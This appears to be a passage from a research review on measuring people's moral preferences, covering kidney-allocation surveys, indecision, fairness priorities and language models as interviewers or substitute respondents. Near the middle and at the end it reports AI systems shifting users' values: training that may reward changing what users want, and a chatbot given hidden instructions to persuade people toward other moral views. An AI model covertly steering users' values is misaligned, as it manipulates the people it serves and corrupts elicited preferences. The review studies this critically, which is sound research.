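Abstract questions do not clearly get more stable answers than dilemmas do. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments of dilemmas were about as stable as answers to items on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a similar questionnaire. Scores that average several items are not always stable either. One team obtained retest correlations of only 0.46 to 0.75 for the five moral foundations, lower than the questionnaire's developers had found.

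### Strong preferences may last longer

Asking how much better an option is may help identify which answers will change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to their own question and said whether one was slightly better, much better or about the same. The comparisons were not moral ones. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

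With only ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though it fits the finding that close kidney choices change most. The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on pairs with a "much better" answer. That gives cleaner data but leaves out the cases people found close, and in a moral survey those are often where a designer most needs guidance.

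### The earlier answer, the later one or an average

Suppose two participants, Ruth and Omar, see the same pair of patients ten times.

| | Answers in order | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A A A A B B B B B B | 0.6 |
| Omar | B A B B A B A B A B | 0.6 |

Ruth and Omar have identical scores because response stability does not depend on the order of the answers. But Ruth appears to have changed her mind, while Omar appears to have no settled view. Four As and six Bs can be arranged in 210 ways, and only two of these contain a single switch, so Ruth's pattern would be unlikely if she were answering at random.

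The case for following Ruth's later answer is that she had more experience by then. If people construct their preferences as they answer, the early choices may be practice. Keswani and colleagues offer this explanation for the participants who simplified their rules, but they also suggest that tired people may fall back on a single attribute to save effort. In that case, the earlier answers reflect more careful thought, and a designer should prefer them.

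The order of Omar's answers carries no information. His last answer was B, but it would have been A if the survey had ended one question sooner. Averaging his answers is more sensible, and records him as leaning slightly towards B. It may be even better to record that he has no firm preference, so that his answers count less than those of someone who always picks A.

Random changes in people's answers also make majorities look smaller. If 70% of people usually favour A, but everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time, a single survey will show about 64% for A (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14). A still wins, but the public looks more divided than it is. Researchers can estimate this effect and adjust for it by asking the same people the same questions again, but not by surveying more people once.

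Averaging works less well if answers tend to change in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot would be. The half of raters who were less consistent across similar requests gave harm scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

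Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so excluding inconsistent raters may simply favour strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not show that excluding inconsistent raters produces a better model.

The argument that some answers should not count at all is more persuasive. In another dataset, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That person probably had no preference that averaging the scores could recover.

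Some technical methods fix one of these policies in advance. Keswani and colleagues describe a method that would suit Ruth because it gives recent choices more weight. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) would suit Omar because it allows for the possibility that recorded preferences have flipped, with a probability that depends on the item. But the first method would follow Omar's latest whim, and the second might treat Ruth's change of mind as a mistake.

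Following the latest answer is also risky when the system can influence that answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training practices may reward a system for changing what its users want. A kidney program has few ways to do this, but chatbots converse with their users. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tests whether they can shift people's moral views.

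### Telling learning from noise

Asking people which of their answers they stand by seems the most respectful solution, and Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to participants. But when *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies and secretly swapped some of their selections, some participants did not report the swap and justified the reply they had rejected. Researchers who show Ruth both answers should therefore avoid telling her which one is hers, because she may defend whichever one they attribute to her.

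The pattern of answers can provide evidence that does not depend on memory. If Ruth now cares more about children, she should also favour parents more often in pairs that the survey does not repeat. If she is only tired, her rule should become simpler during each session and more complex again after a rest, whereas a lesson she has learned should carry over to the next session.

Researchers can also try to cause reasoned changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against some of their judgments between rounds. If only a random half read the arguments, any extra changes in that half would be due to the arguments. A further round could show whether those changes lasted. Participants' own explanations would also help.

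A survey with room for only a few extra questions could repeat some pairs within one session and again a week later. If people change their answers as often after ten minutes as after a week, the changes are probably noise. If they change them much more often after a week, something has changed during that week. Keswani and colleagues included both kinds of repeat but combined them in one response stability score. People may also remember a pair they saw ten minutes ago, so shuffling the rows matters most for these short gaps.

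None of these studies followed anyone for more than about three weeks. Their participants were online volunteers judging hypothetical cases, and the kidney studies cover only one kind of decision. Someone who later joins a waiting list or donates a kidney to a relative may change their mind for reasons a two-week survey could not capture. An allocation program used for years would need new answers from time to time, even if every original respondent had been perfectly consistent.

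## Interviews, indecision and what a pair of options leaves out

Repeating a question shows whether a respondent's answer changes, but not the reasoning behind it. When researchers ask for that reasoning, people describe rules that are hard to infer from their choices alone, and some say they would rather not choose at all.

### Twenty people think aloud

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults online about kidney allocation between January and July 2024. Most were women and most were liberal, and the researchers did not look for people with medical knowledge. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three pairs.

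The interviewer made up the first pair on the spot from two attributes the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, where many people had changed their answers to them. In the last pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while B had none and would gain 20. Twelve participants chose A.

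People who agreed that an attribute mattered often disagreed about why. Some considered time on the waiting list because they saw it as a sign of urgency, some because they saw it as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Some used a patient's drinking to predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for damaging the old one. Two people with these different views of drinking could answer every pair in a survey identically and still disagree about a patient who has been sober for ten years.

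Half the participants used a threshold or another rule that gave some units of an attribute more weight than others. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four took waiting time seriously only once it approached the 5 to 10 years that people survive on dialysis on average. This threshold came partly from the interviewers, who had supplied that figure.

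Participants also simplified the comparison itself. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small. Another decided by years of life and looked at dependents only if the years were close. A third counted the points in each patient's favour, then gave extra credit for dependents and years of life.

During their interviews, four people changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One first said that working hours should not matter, but then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information might change them. A respondent who pictures a dependent as a toddler one day and a teenager the next may give different answers even if their values haven't changed.

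At the end, participants rated five descriptions of how people decide. Most said giving each attribute a weight came closest to what they had done, though they could only say which weights were larger. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Thinking aloud gave the researchers more detail, but it also relies on self-report, so people may leave out considerations they are unaware of or would rather not mention.

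### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

Suppose a respondent thinks that having any children counts for as much as 10 years of life, and that further children add nothing.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Respondent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | No children, gains 18 years | One child, gains 10 years | B |
| Second pair | One child, gains 18 years | Two children, gains 10 years | A |

In both pairs, A would gain eight more years and B has one more child. A weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same difference in utility and predicts the same answer to each. A researcher who fitted a weighted sum would attribute the respondent's answers to noise, although the respondent followed a rule exactly.

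Two interviewees counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. A weighted sum needs an extra term for each such rule, and the rules differ from person to person.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn each person's rules from their choices. Their model first converts each attribute level into a score, using a curve that can take any shape as long as it never changes direction. It then adds up the scores and compares the patients, in one version with the usual logit formula. For the respondent above, the curve for children would jump between zero and one and then stay flat. One attribute can also change the curves for the others.

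Cousins and colleagues fitted the model separately to each participant in Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney surveys. They also fitted it to five simulated people they had programmed to use rules like those from the interviews. The table shows how often three kinds of model predicted choices the researchers had held back.

| | Two-stage model | Weighted sum (logit) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
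| First survey (15 people) | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Second survey (40 people) | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| Simulated people (5) | 89% | 85% | 82% |

The new model predicted real people's choices hardly any better than a weighted sum did. This does not show that people add up weights, since the weighted sum was right 85% of the time even for simulated people who used thresholds and simple counts. That is presumably because different rules often favour the same patient.

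The main benefit is that a designer can read the curves. In the model of one participant's choices, years of life appeared to matter only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent appeared to matter much more than the second. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. That gap is too small to confirm that the person used those rules, and asking the person would be a better test.

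The two-stage model also cannot represent someone ignoring small differences. If a two-year difference in waiting time never counts, anywhere on the scale, the curve has to be flat everywhere, so a ten-year difference doesn't count either.

### When people would rather flip a coin

All these models assume that the respondent is willing to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (*Indecision Modeling*, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed two groups 15 pairs of patients who needed a kidney. One group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the other could also answer "flip a coin".

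| | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When one group had to choose between two patients, the more popular patient received 83% of the answers. A second group could also flip a coin, and did so in 30% of its answers. Splitting those coin flips evenly gives the more popular patient 77%, and leaving them out gives 89%, so neither method reproduces the forced choices. The 77% figure is evidence against the common assumption that people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal and would pick at random if forced to choose.

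If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the would-be coin flips must have gone to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Many people therefore had a preference but did not want to act on it. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. Forcing a choice made a weak preference look like a rule, as it did in the crash dilemmas when people could not answer "treat equally".

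McElfresh and colleagues then modeled possible reasons for indecision. People might decline to choose because the patients are too similar, both are very deserving, neither is deserving enough, or each is better in some respect. Every model gives the coin flip its own score, which is compared with the scores for the two patients. They fitted the models to 20 answers from each person and tested them on another 20.

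No single reason explained everyone's coin flips. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the similarity model fit best for 29 and the "both very deserving" model for 22. A neural network, which doesn't identify a reason, fit best for 30. For 11 people, the best-fitting model predicted a coin flip when one patient was much better than the other, which makes little sense as a motive. This result and the small number of answers per person make the best-fitting model weak evidence of why someone declined to choose.

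The conflict-based model wasn't the best fit for anyone, but it made the extreme assumption that people decide readily only if one patient is clearly better on every attribute. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out milder forms of conflict. A coin flip can also have other meanings. When Dickerson and colleagues gave language models pairs of kidney patients, one of their alternatives to the coin was "Both patients deserve the kidney".

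### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a way to separate conflict from indifference. Their model represents a person as having several weighted priorities, such as saving the most years of life and protecting children, which may favour different options. It keeps a total for each side rather than immediately subtracting one from the other.

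Suppose a respondent's priorities give 0.45 points to patient A, who has children, and 0.50 to patient B, who would live longer. In another pair, they give 0.05 to one patient for drinking slightly less and nothing to the other. The difference is 0.05 in both pairs, so a logit model predicts the same choice probabilities for each. In Flanigan and Si's model, the first pair produces conflict because the two totals have a large sum but a small difference, while the second produces indifference because the sum is also small.

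Conflict of this kind seems common in hard cases. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for hedging, self-correction, discomfort and back-and-forth reasoning. Eighteen participants showed at least one of these signs, and eight showed them on two or more of the three pairs. One participant chose A in the last pair and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These criteria are broader than the ones Keswani and colleagues used to count six participants as unsure, and the interviewers had deliberately picked difficult pairs.

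To test the effect of forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities, one for each attribute of the candidates. When a simulated person was torn or indifferent, they used one of three habits to answer. The software estimated their weights as if they were answering normally. The researchers then measured how much utility the person would lose if a system used those weights to choose among five candidates.

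| How the person settled a choice they could not make | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that clearly favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

(Average losses are a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst losses a share of the largest such gap.)

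On average, the system still made nearly the right decisions, but the weights were further off, by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. For example, people who fell back on their most important priority appeared to care about it more than they actually did. These errors matter if a designer publishes the weights as a statement of what the public values, or if an unusual case arises.

Letting people say that they cannot decide avoids these distortions and can also shorten the survey. A choice between one more child and 7 more years of life shows only whether someone values a child at more or less than 7 years, but a person who is torn between the two must value a child at near 7 years.

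In one set of simulations, software that used undecided answers brought the total error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. The error was still 0.16 when the simulated people always chose, even though they chose exactly as the software assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34. Asking whether people were torn or indifferent made almost no difference to how quickly the error fell, so a single "I cannot decide" button would be enough for estimating weights.

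Real surveys would probably gain less from an indecision button, because the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real respondents may press the button to save effort. The software also chose each question based on earlier answers, and Flanigan and Si expect smaller gains when questions are random. Forced choices did better when indecision was extremely common, but only because the simulated people could still resolve every hard case in a well-behaved way.

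### A preference that no single pair can show

So far, each priority has concerned only the two patients on the screen, but some people care about the overall pattern of decisions. In Flanigan and Si's full model, a priority ranks decision rules, which specify what to do in every case.

Suppose a hospital will have one kidney this month and one next month. Each time, it must choose between a patient from the north of the city and an equally ill patient from the south, and the patient who misses out is harmed. Half the population lives in each area, and a respondent called Lena wants the harm shared in the same proportion. The hospital could follow any of four rules.

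| Kidney this month | Kidney next month | Harm to north / south | Lena's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0% / 100% | Bad |
| North | South | 50% / 50% | Good |
| South | North | 50% / 50% | Good |
| South | South | 100% / 0% | Bad |

Lena is asked in a survey whether this month's kidney should go to a patient in the north or one in the south. She wants kidneys shared proportionately between the regions, so she would choose the region that won't get next month's. She isn't told which region that is, so her concern for proportion favours neither patient. The same is true when she is asked about next month's kidney. Her answers will look just like those of someone who does not care how the harm is shared.

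Flanigan and Si define this in terms of a rule's behaviour in all other cases, which they call the background. For each background F, they calculate how much better a priority rates choosing A in this case than choosing B:

Δ(F) = u(F, with A chosen here) − u(F, with B chosen here)

Here u is the score of a whole rule under the priority. A priority is perfectly separable if Δ is the same for every background, as it is for someone who always wants to save the patient with more years to gain. It is perfectly inseparable if Δ is a fixed amount δ for half the backgrounds and −δ for the other half, as it is for Lena.

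They prove that removing a perfectly inseparable priority from the model changes nothing about the pairwise answers except, perhaps, how random they look. No number of pairwise answers can therefore reveal the priority's weight, which could be anything from zero to just below one. Depending on the set of cases, three familiar ideas of fairness can be inseparable in this way: proportionality, egalitarianism (nobody should get too little in the long run) and equal treatment (cases that differ only in something like race should have the same outcome).

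The resulting errors can be large. Someone might give equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, and be asked separately about two goods that could each go to a relative or a stranger. In each question, both options are equally unequal, so the small preference for family decides the answer. Software fitted to these answers would treat family as the person's only priority and give the relative both goods. By the person's own weights, that allocation scores 0.10, while giving one good to each scores 0.95.

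A priority that is not perfectly balanced does affect people's choices, but researchers may misread the effect. Suppose the north has 55% of the population, so Lena now wants 55% of kidneys to go there. Flanigan and Si measure proportionality by squaring the difference between each area's share of kidneys and its target share, adding the squares and negating the sum.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Both kidneys to the north | −0.405 |
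| One to each area | −0.005 |
| Both kidneys to the south | −0.605 |

If next month's kidney goes to the south, choosing the north now improves the score by 0.600. If it goes to the north, choosing the south now improves the score by 0.400. Someone who averages over the two possibilities will lean towards the north, both now and when asked about next month. Standard software can fit these answers perfectly with the rule "always choose the north", which puts all the harm on the south.

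These results assume that respondents treat every background even-handedly, but real people may not. If Lena believes that the hospital has favoured the north for years, she may choose the south every time. Her answers would then reflect a concern for proportion but look like a bias towards the south, and a program that copied this apparent bias would keep favouring the south after the imbalance had gone.

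### Who should come next

Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked questions that took earlier allocations into account. They described an epidemic with too few doses of a cure and asked 33 online workers to compare plans for distributing them. Each plan had three phases and gave priority in each phase to one of six overlapping groups, such as the elderly, caregivers or essential workers. Participants answered 20 questions, each showing how many people in every group would be cured, die or remain at risk.

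The model scores a situation by adding up, over all groups,

weight × the smaller of (share cured, threshold)

A group's weight therefore counts only until the share of its members who are cured reaches the group's threshold. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 30%, and the elderly have a weight of 0.3 and a threshold of 80%. At first, curing another 10% of caregivers adds 0.05 to the score and curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.03, so caregivers get priority. Once 30% of caregivers are cured, further doses for them add nothing, so the elderly get priority.

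Caregivers were most often the top priority when few people had been cured. The elderly and people who had followed public health advice gained priority later. Participants' written reasons broadly matched the weights the model inferred, but the sample was too small to establish statistical significance. When the formula's weights are positive, a group's claim can weaken but never strengthen as more of its members are cured, so the formula itself partly produced the general pattern of declining priority.

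Chen and colleagues describe these preferences as dynamic, but in the example the weights and thresholds stay the same and only the answer to "who next?" changes. Some changed answers in repeated surveys could have a similar cause if respondents have different ideas about who has already been served.

### In defence of the pair

Chen and colleagues' questions were still pairwise comparisons. Lena could also easily answer a pairwise question that asked her to choose between "both kidneys to the north" and "one to each area". Her difficulty comes from being asked about one allocation at a time, rather than from being offered two options.

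Comparing whole rules soon becomes impractical, however. Two allocations with two candidates each allow four rules, but 20 such allocations allow more than a million. Researchers therefore have to summarise the rules, for instance by showing the share of kidneys that goes to each area, and respondents can react only to the patterns in the summary. Plans like those in the epidemic study also take much more effort to read than a table about two patients.

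Questions about two patients remain useful where people mainly care about the patients themselves. Respondents need no training, researchers can collect enough answers to estimate weights, and simple models predicted about 90% of the choices in the kidney surveys. Researchers can also model many of the known faults, using curves for thresholds and a third answer for indecision. Interviews uncovered the thresholds, but they covered only three pairs per person, far too few to estimate anyone's weights. Flanigan and Si do not want to abandon pairwise comparisons. Their proof means that better statistics cannot recover a priority that doesn't show up in people's choices, so researchers have to learn about it another way.

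### Asking for the priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, an approach they call priority-aware learning. Respondents would first describe in their own words how a system should and should not behave. They would then choose between pairs of options and explain their choices, and the explanations might reveal priorities they had not mentioned. Software would turn each priority into a formula and use the comparisons only to estimate how much weight each priority carries, reinterpreting earlier answers whenever a new priority appeared.

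If the software included proportion among Lena's priorities, it would no longer infer in the 55% case that she wants to favour the north every time. In the 50% case, her answers to questions about single allocations would still not show how much weight she gives to proportion. Researchers would have to ask her to compare whole rules, or ask how much proportion matters to her, which brings back the problems of importance ratings.

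Turning words into formulas is also difficult. "Share the harm fairly between areas" could mean in proportion to each area's share of the population or of the waiting list. It could also be a strict limit or a goal to weigh against others, and Lena may not know which she means. Flanigan and Si suggest that the software keep several interpretations open and ask further questions when the difference would affect a decision. They have not yet tested the procedure on real respondents. It would also require someone to ask "why?" after each comparison, which could be expensive. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20 to talk through three comparisons.

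## Elicitation by conversation and role-play with language models

Researchers can use a language model to ask people "why?" after every answer, at far lower cost than hiring a human interviewer. They have also used models to infer people's values from their words or actions, and to generate answers in place of human respondents. In all three uses, the model's own tendencies can affect the results and are hard to tell apart from the respondents' views.

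### Interviews that end in a written value

Generative active task elicitation, which dates from 2023, is the general method of using a language model as an interviewer. The model asks open questions or makes up cases for a person to judge, choosing each question based on earlier answers. It then uses the whole conversation to predict what the person would want in new cases. The method resembles active learning but doesn't require a fixed list of attributes beforehand. For example, if someone says that a patient's dependents matter, the model can ask whether an adult son counts.

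Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation and tried it with 500 Americans selected to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider in its reply.

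People often start with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". To find out what the person pays attention to when making this kind of choice, the interviewer model's instructions suggest asking what good thing a rule protects, when the person last lived by the value, or whom they admire for it. Only considerations that matter for their own sake count as values. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but only the wish for an intimate setting is a value.

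The interview ends with a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% of them produced one. Cards are more specific than the words in a questionnaire. One card on honesty might describe matching claims to the evidence, another avoiding misunderstandings, and a third speaking authentically even when it is hard.

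In the next stage, participants compared values. GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser or answered "not sure". If a majority agreed, the software recorded a link between the two values for that context. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages in which a link from a highly ranked item counts for more. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in this ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. This is a single example, and the value came up in only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations.

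### What "well represented" does not test

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place on the graph. The method also scored higher on such questions than two exercises in which similar groups of people voted on one another's written statements.

These figures measure satisfaction with the process. People who have edited a card until they like it are likely to say that it represents them. Nobody had trained a chatbot on the graph, so participants could not judge how such a chatbot would behave. The figures also don't show whether a card predicts its author's verdict on a new case, or whether a second interview a week later would produce the same card.

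Participants also looked at several cards and selected those that would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They selected cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are so broad that hardly anyone could object to them.

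The method may also miss some important disagreements. Someone who believes that abortion is killing might sincerely endorse a card about helping the girl find wise mentors and still want the chatbot to advise her against an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues regard many such conflicts as illusory because they don't count slogans as values, but a designer still has to decide what the chatbot will tell her.

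GPT-4 wrote the stories in the comparison stage to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. They could measure this effect by giving a random half of participants a story in which the person changes values in the opposite direction. If most people in each half approved of the change they read about, the votes would reflect the storytelling.

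### Inferring privacy values from a game

An interview still depends on people describing what matters to them. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) tried to infer it from how people act in a role-playing game. Ten people, in two groups, played themselves in a game about digital privacy, while a researcher described the scenes and played the other characters. In one of the eight main scenes, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account and a secure password, and the players decide whether to spend time helping him. Players recorded their reasons in a diary and later compared the game with their own lives.

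The researchers gave these records to a version of ChatGPT, along with material on anthropology and instructions to look for tensions and context rather than fixed traits. The model wrote a prose profile of each player. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a 50% discount. The model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. A version without the anthropological material predicted 68%, and one that had only the players' records, with no information about the game, predicted 51%, which is about chance.

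This is a better test than asking players whether they liked their profiles, because the predictions could turn out to be wrong. But it covers only 100 answers from ten people, so the gap between 81% and 68% is uncertain. Interpreting the result also requires knowing how well a simple rule would do, such as always predicting the cautious answer. If most people would refuse to give their card details to an unfamiliar website, a model can predict that answer without any insight into a particular player.

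The model correctly predicted only six of one player's ten answers, which shows a limit of observing a group. The player, who had a background in law enforcement, seemed confident about digital security and influenced the others, but deferred to the group when uncertain. As a result, the game never tested what the player knew.

Players also learned from the game. One had always used public Wi-Fi without concern and learned about the risks while playing. Players could also consult ChatGPT during the game. Their later answers may therefore be better informed than their earlier ones, but they are a less reliable guide to what the players valued beforehand. In addition, the questions were about what players would do themselves, not what rule they would want a system to follow.

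### Inferring values from a month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used ordinary conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values, rating from 1 to 6 how much each description of a person resembled them. A language model then tried to give the same ratings using only the chats.

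It matched the participant's rating 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, random guesses would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The chats therefore seem to contain some information about participants' values, though always guessing the most typical rating might also beat 44%.

Twenty participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the model's. Of those five, one had misread some questionnaire items and another thought she had stayed too close to the middle of the scale, so the questionnaire was not a perfect standard either.

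Some errors occurred because the model assumed that participants did not care about topics they had not mentioned. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. It also cited another participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. A designer could reduce such errors by letting the model answer "no evidence" and then ask about the missing topic.

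When the first participant read the model's explanation for choosing 2, he began to doubt his own answer of 5. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. In an earlier experiment, people similarly defended chatbot replies that they had rejected. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but that figure may reflect persuasion as well as accuracy. As one remedy, Yun and colleagues suggest asking people for their own view before showing them the model's.

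The researchers also had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 77 for answers based on the chats, 73 for those based on the questionnaire, and 51 for those based on random values. It is not clear that a month of chat is worth the loss of privacy. Seventeen participants worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values.

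### Letting a model answer instead

The best evidence for using a model's predictions instead of asking people comes from Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave Americans and GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other attributes. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. None of the human results were public when the model answered, so it could not have memorised them.

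| | People | Model, answering at once | Model, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person on the same pair | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same answer when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life relative to income (people = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Weight of hardship at work relative to income (people = 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

(The figures for the model follow from published correlations and regression coefficients.)

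The model's choice predicted a random person's choice more accurately than another person's choice did, because the model's answers were less random and usually matched the majority's preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first.

The model predicted more choices correctly when it reasoned before answering, but it then valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did. When it answered immediately, its trade-off rates were closer to people's, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. A designer who checked only how many choices each version predicted correctly would therefore pick the one with the less accurate trade-off rates.

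The model also approximated a typical American's answers rather than those of individual respondents. Giving it a respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions did not noticeably improve its predictions. The study also measured what people want for themselves, which can differ from their moral views, since someone may want a long life without believing that a kidney should go to whichever patient will live longest.

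### Models and the kidney

Dickerson and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and 2025 the same pairs of kidney patients that people had judged in earlier surveys. On 14 pairs described by age, drinking and dependents, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%, so their answers understate how much people disagree.

When patients differed only in age or drinking habits, most models favoured the same patients as the majority of people. But Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer dependents, while people favoured those with more. When patients differed in several attributes, people generally prioritised age over drinking habits, and many models did the reverse.

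The models matched people closely on pairs where almost everyone agreed, which is where a survey is least necessary. On the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, they often chose the patient fewer respondents preferred. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and expected working hours, and less to waiting time.

Most of the models also hardly ever expressed indecision by answering "flip a coin" when they could, unlike the people in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,960 answers from 132 people and tested them on further answers from the same people. Fine-tuning made these models flip coins more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

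The best fine-tuned model predicted 66% of answers when a coin flip was an option, up from 45% before fine-tuning. A decision tree, which is far simpler and easier to inspect, reached 64% with the same data. Newer models may match people's answers more closely without fine-tuning, but researchers would have to survey people to find out, which removes much of the saving from using a model.

### When the conversation shifts the values

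When a language model interviews people, the answers still come from them, but the conversation may change the values it is supposed to record. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After writing advice on each, they rated their own values.

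Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants reason without recommending a decision or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

People who had chatted gave more weight than the readers did to personal concerns, mainly success and power, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others. Depending on the model, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 64 to 69% of the group. The difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model.

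The live conversation may have had this effect because it could raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the dilemma. A conversation with a human might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

Timing matters most for a designer, because ratings collected straight after an interview may record a passing shift. Asking again after a break would be safer. Moral Graph Elicitation produces the values card during the conversation, when any shift is likely to be strongest. Using several models as interviewers would not reveal the problem, since all three moved people in the same direction. Asking participants whether they trusted the chatbot would not help either, since their opinions of it did not predict who would shift.

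A model instructed to persuade can have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. After rating each act, participants chatted with a bot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the bot had hidden instructions to argue for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

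| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Bot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate shifts had standardised effect sizes of 0.74 to 1.58, though the 1.58 comes from only 26 people. Participants found the persuasive bot no less likeable and no more convincing than the neutral one.

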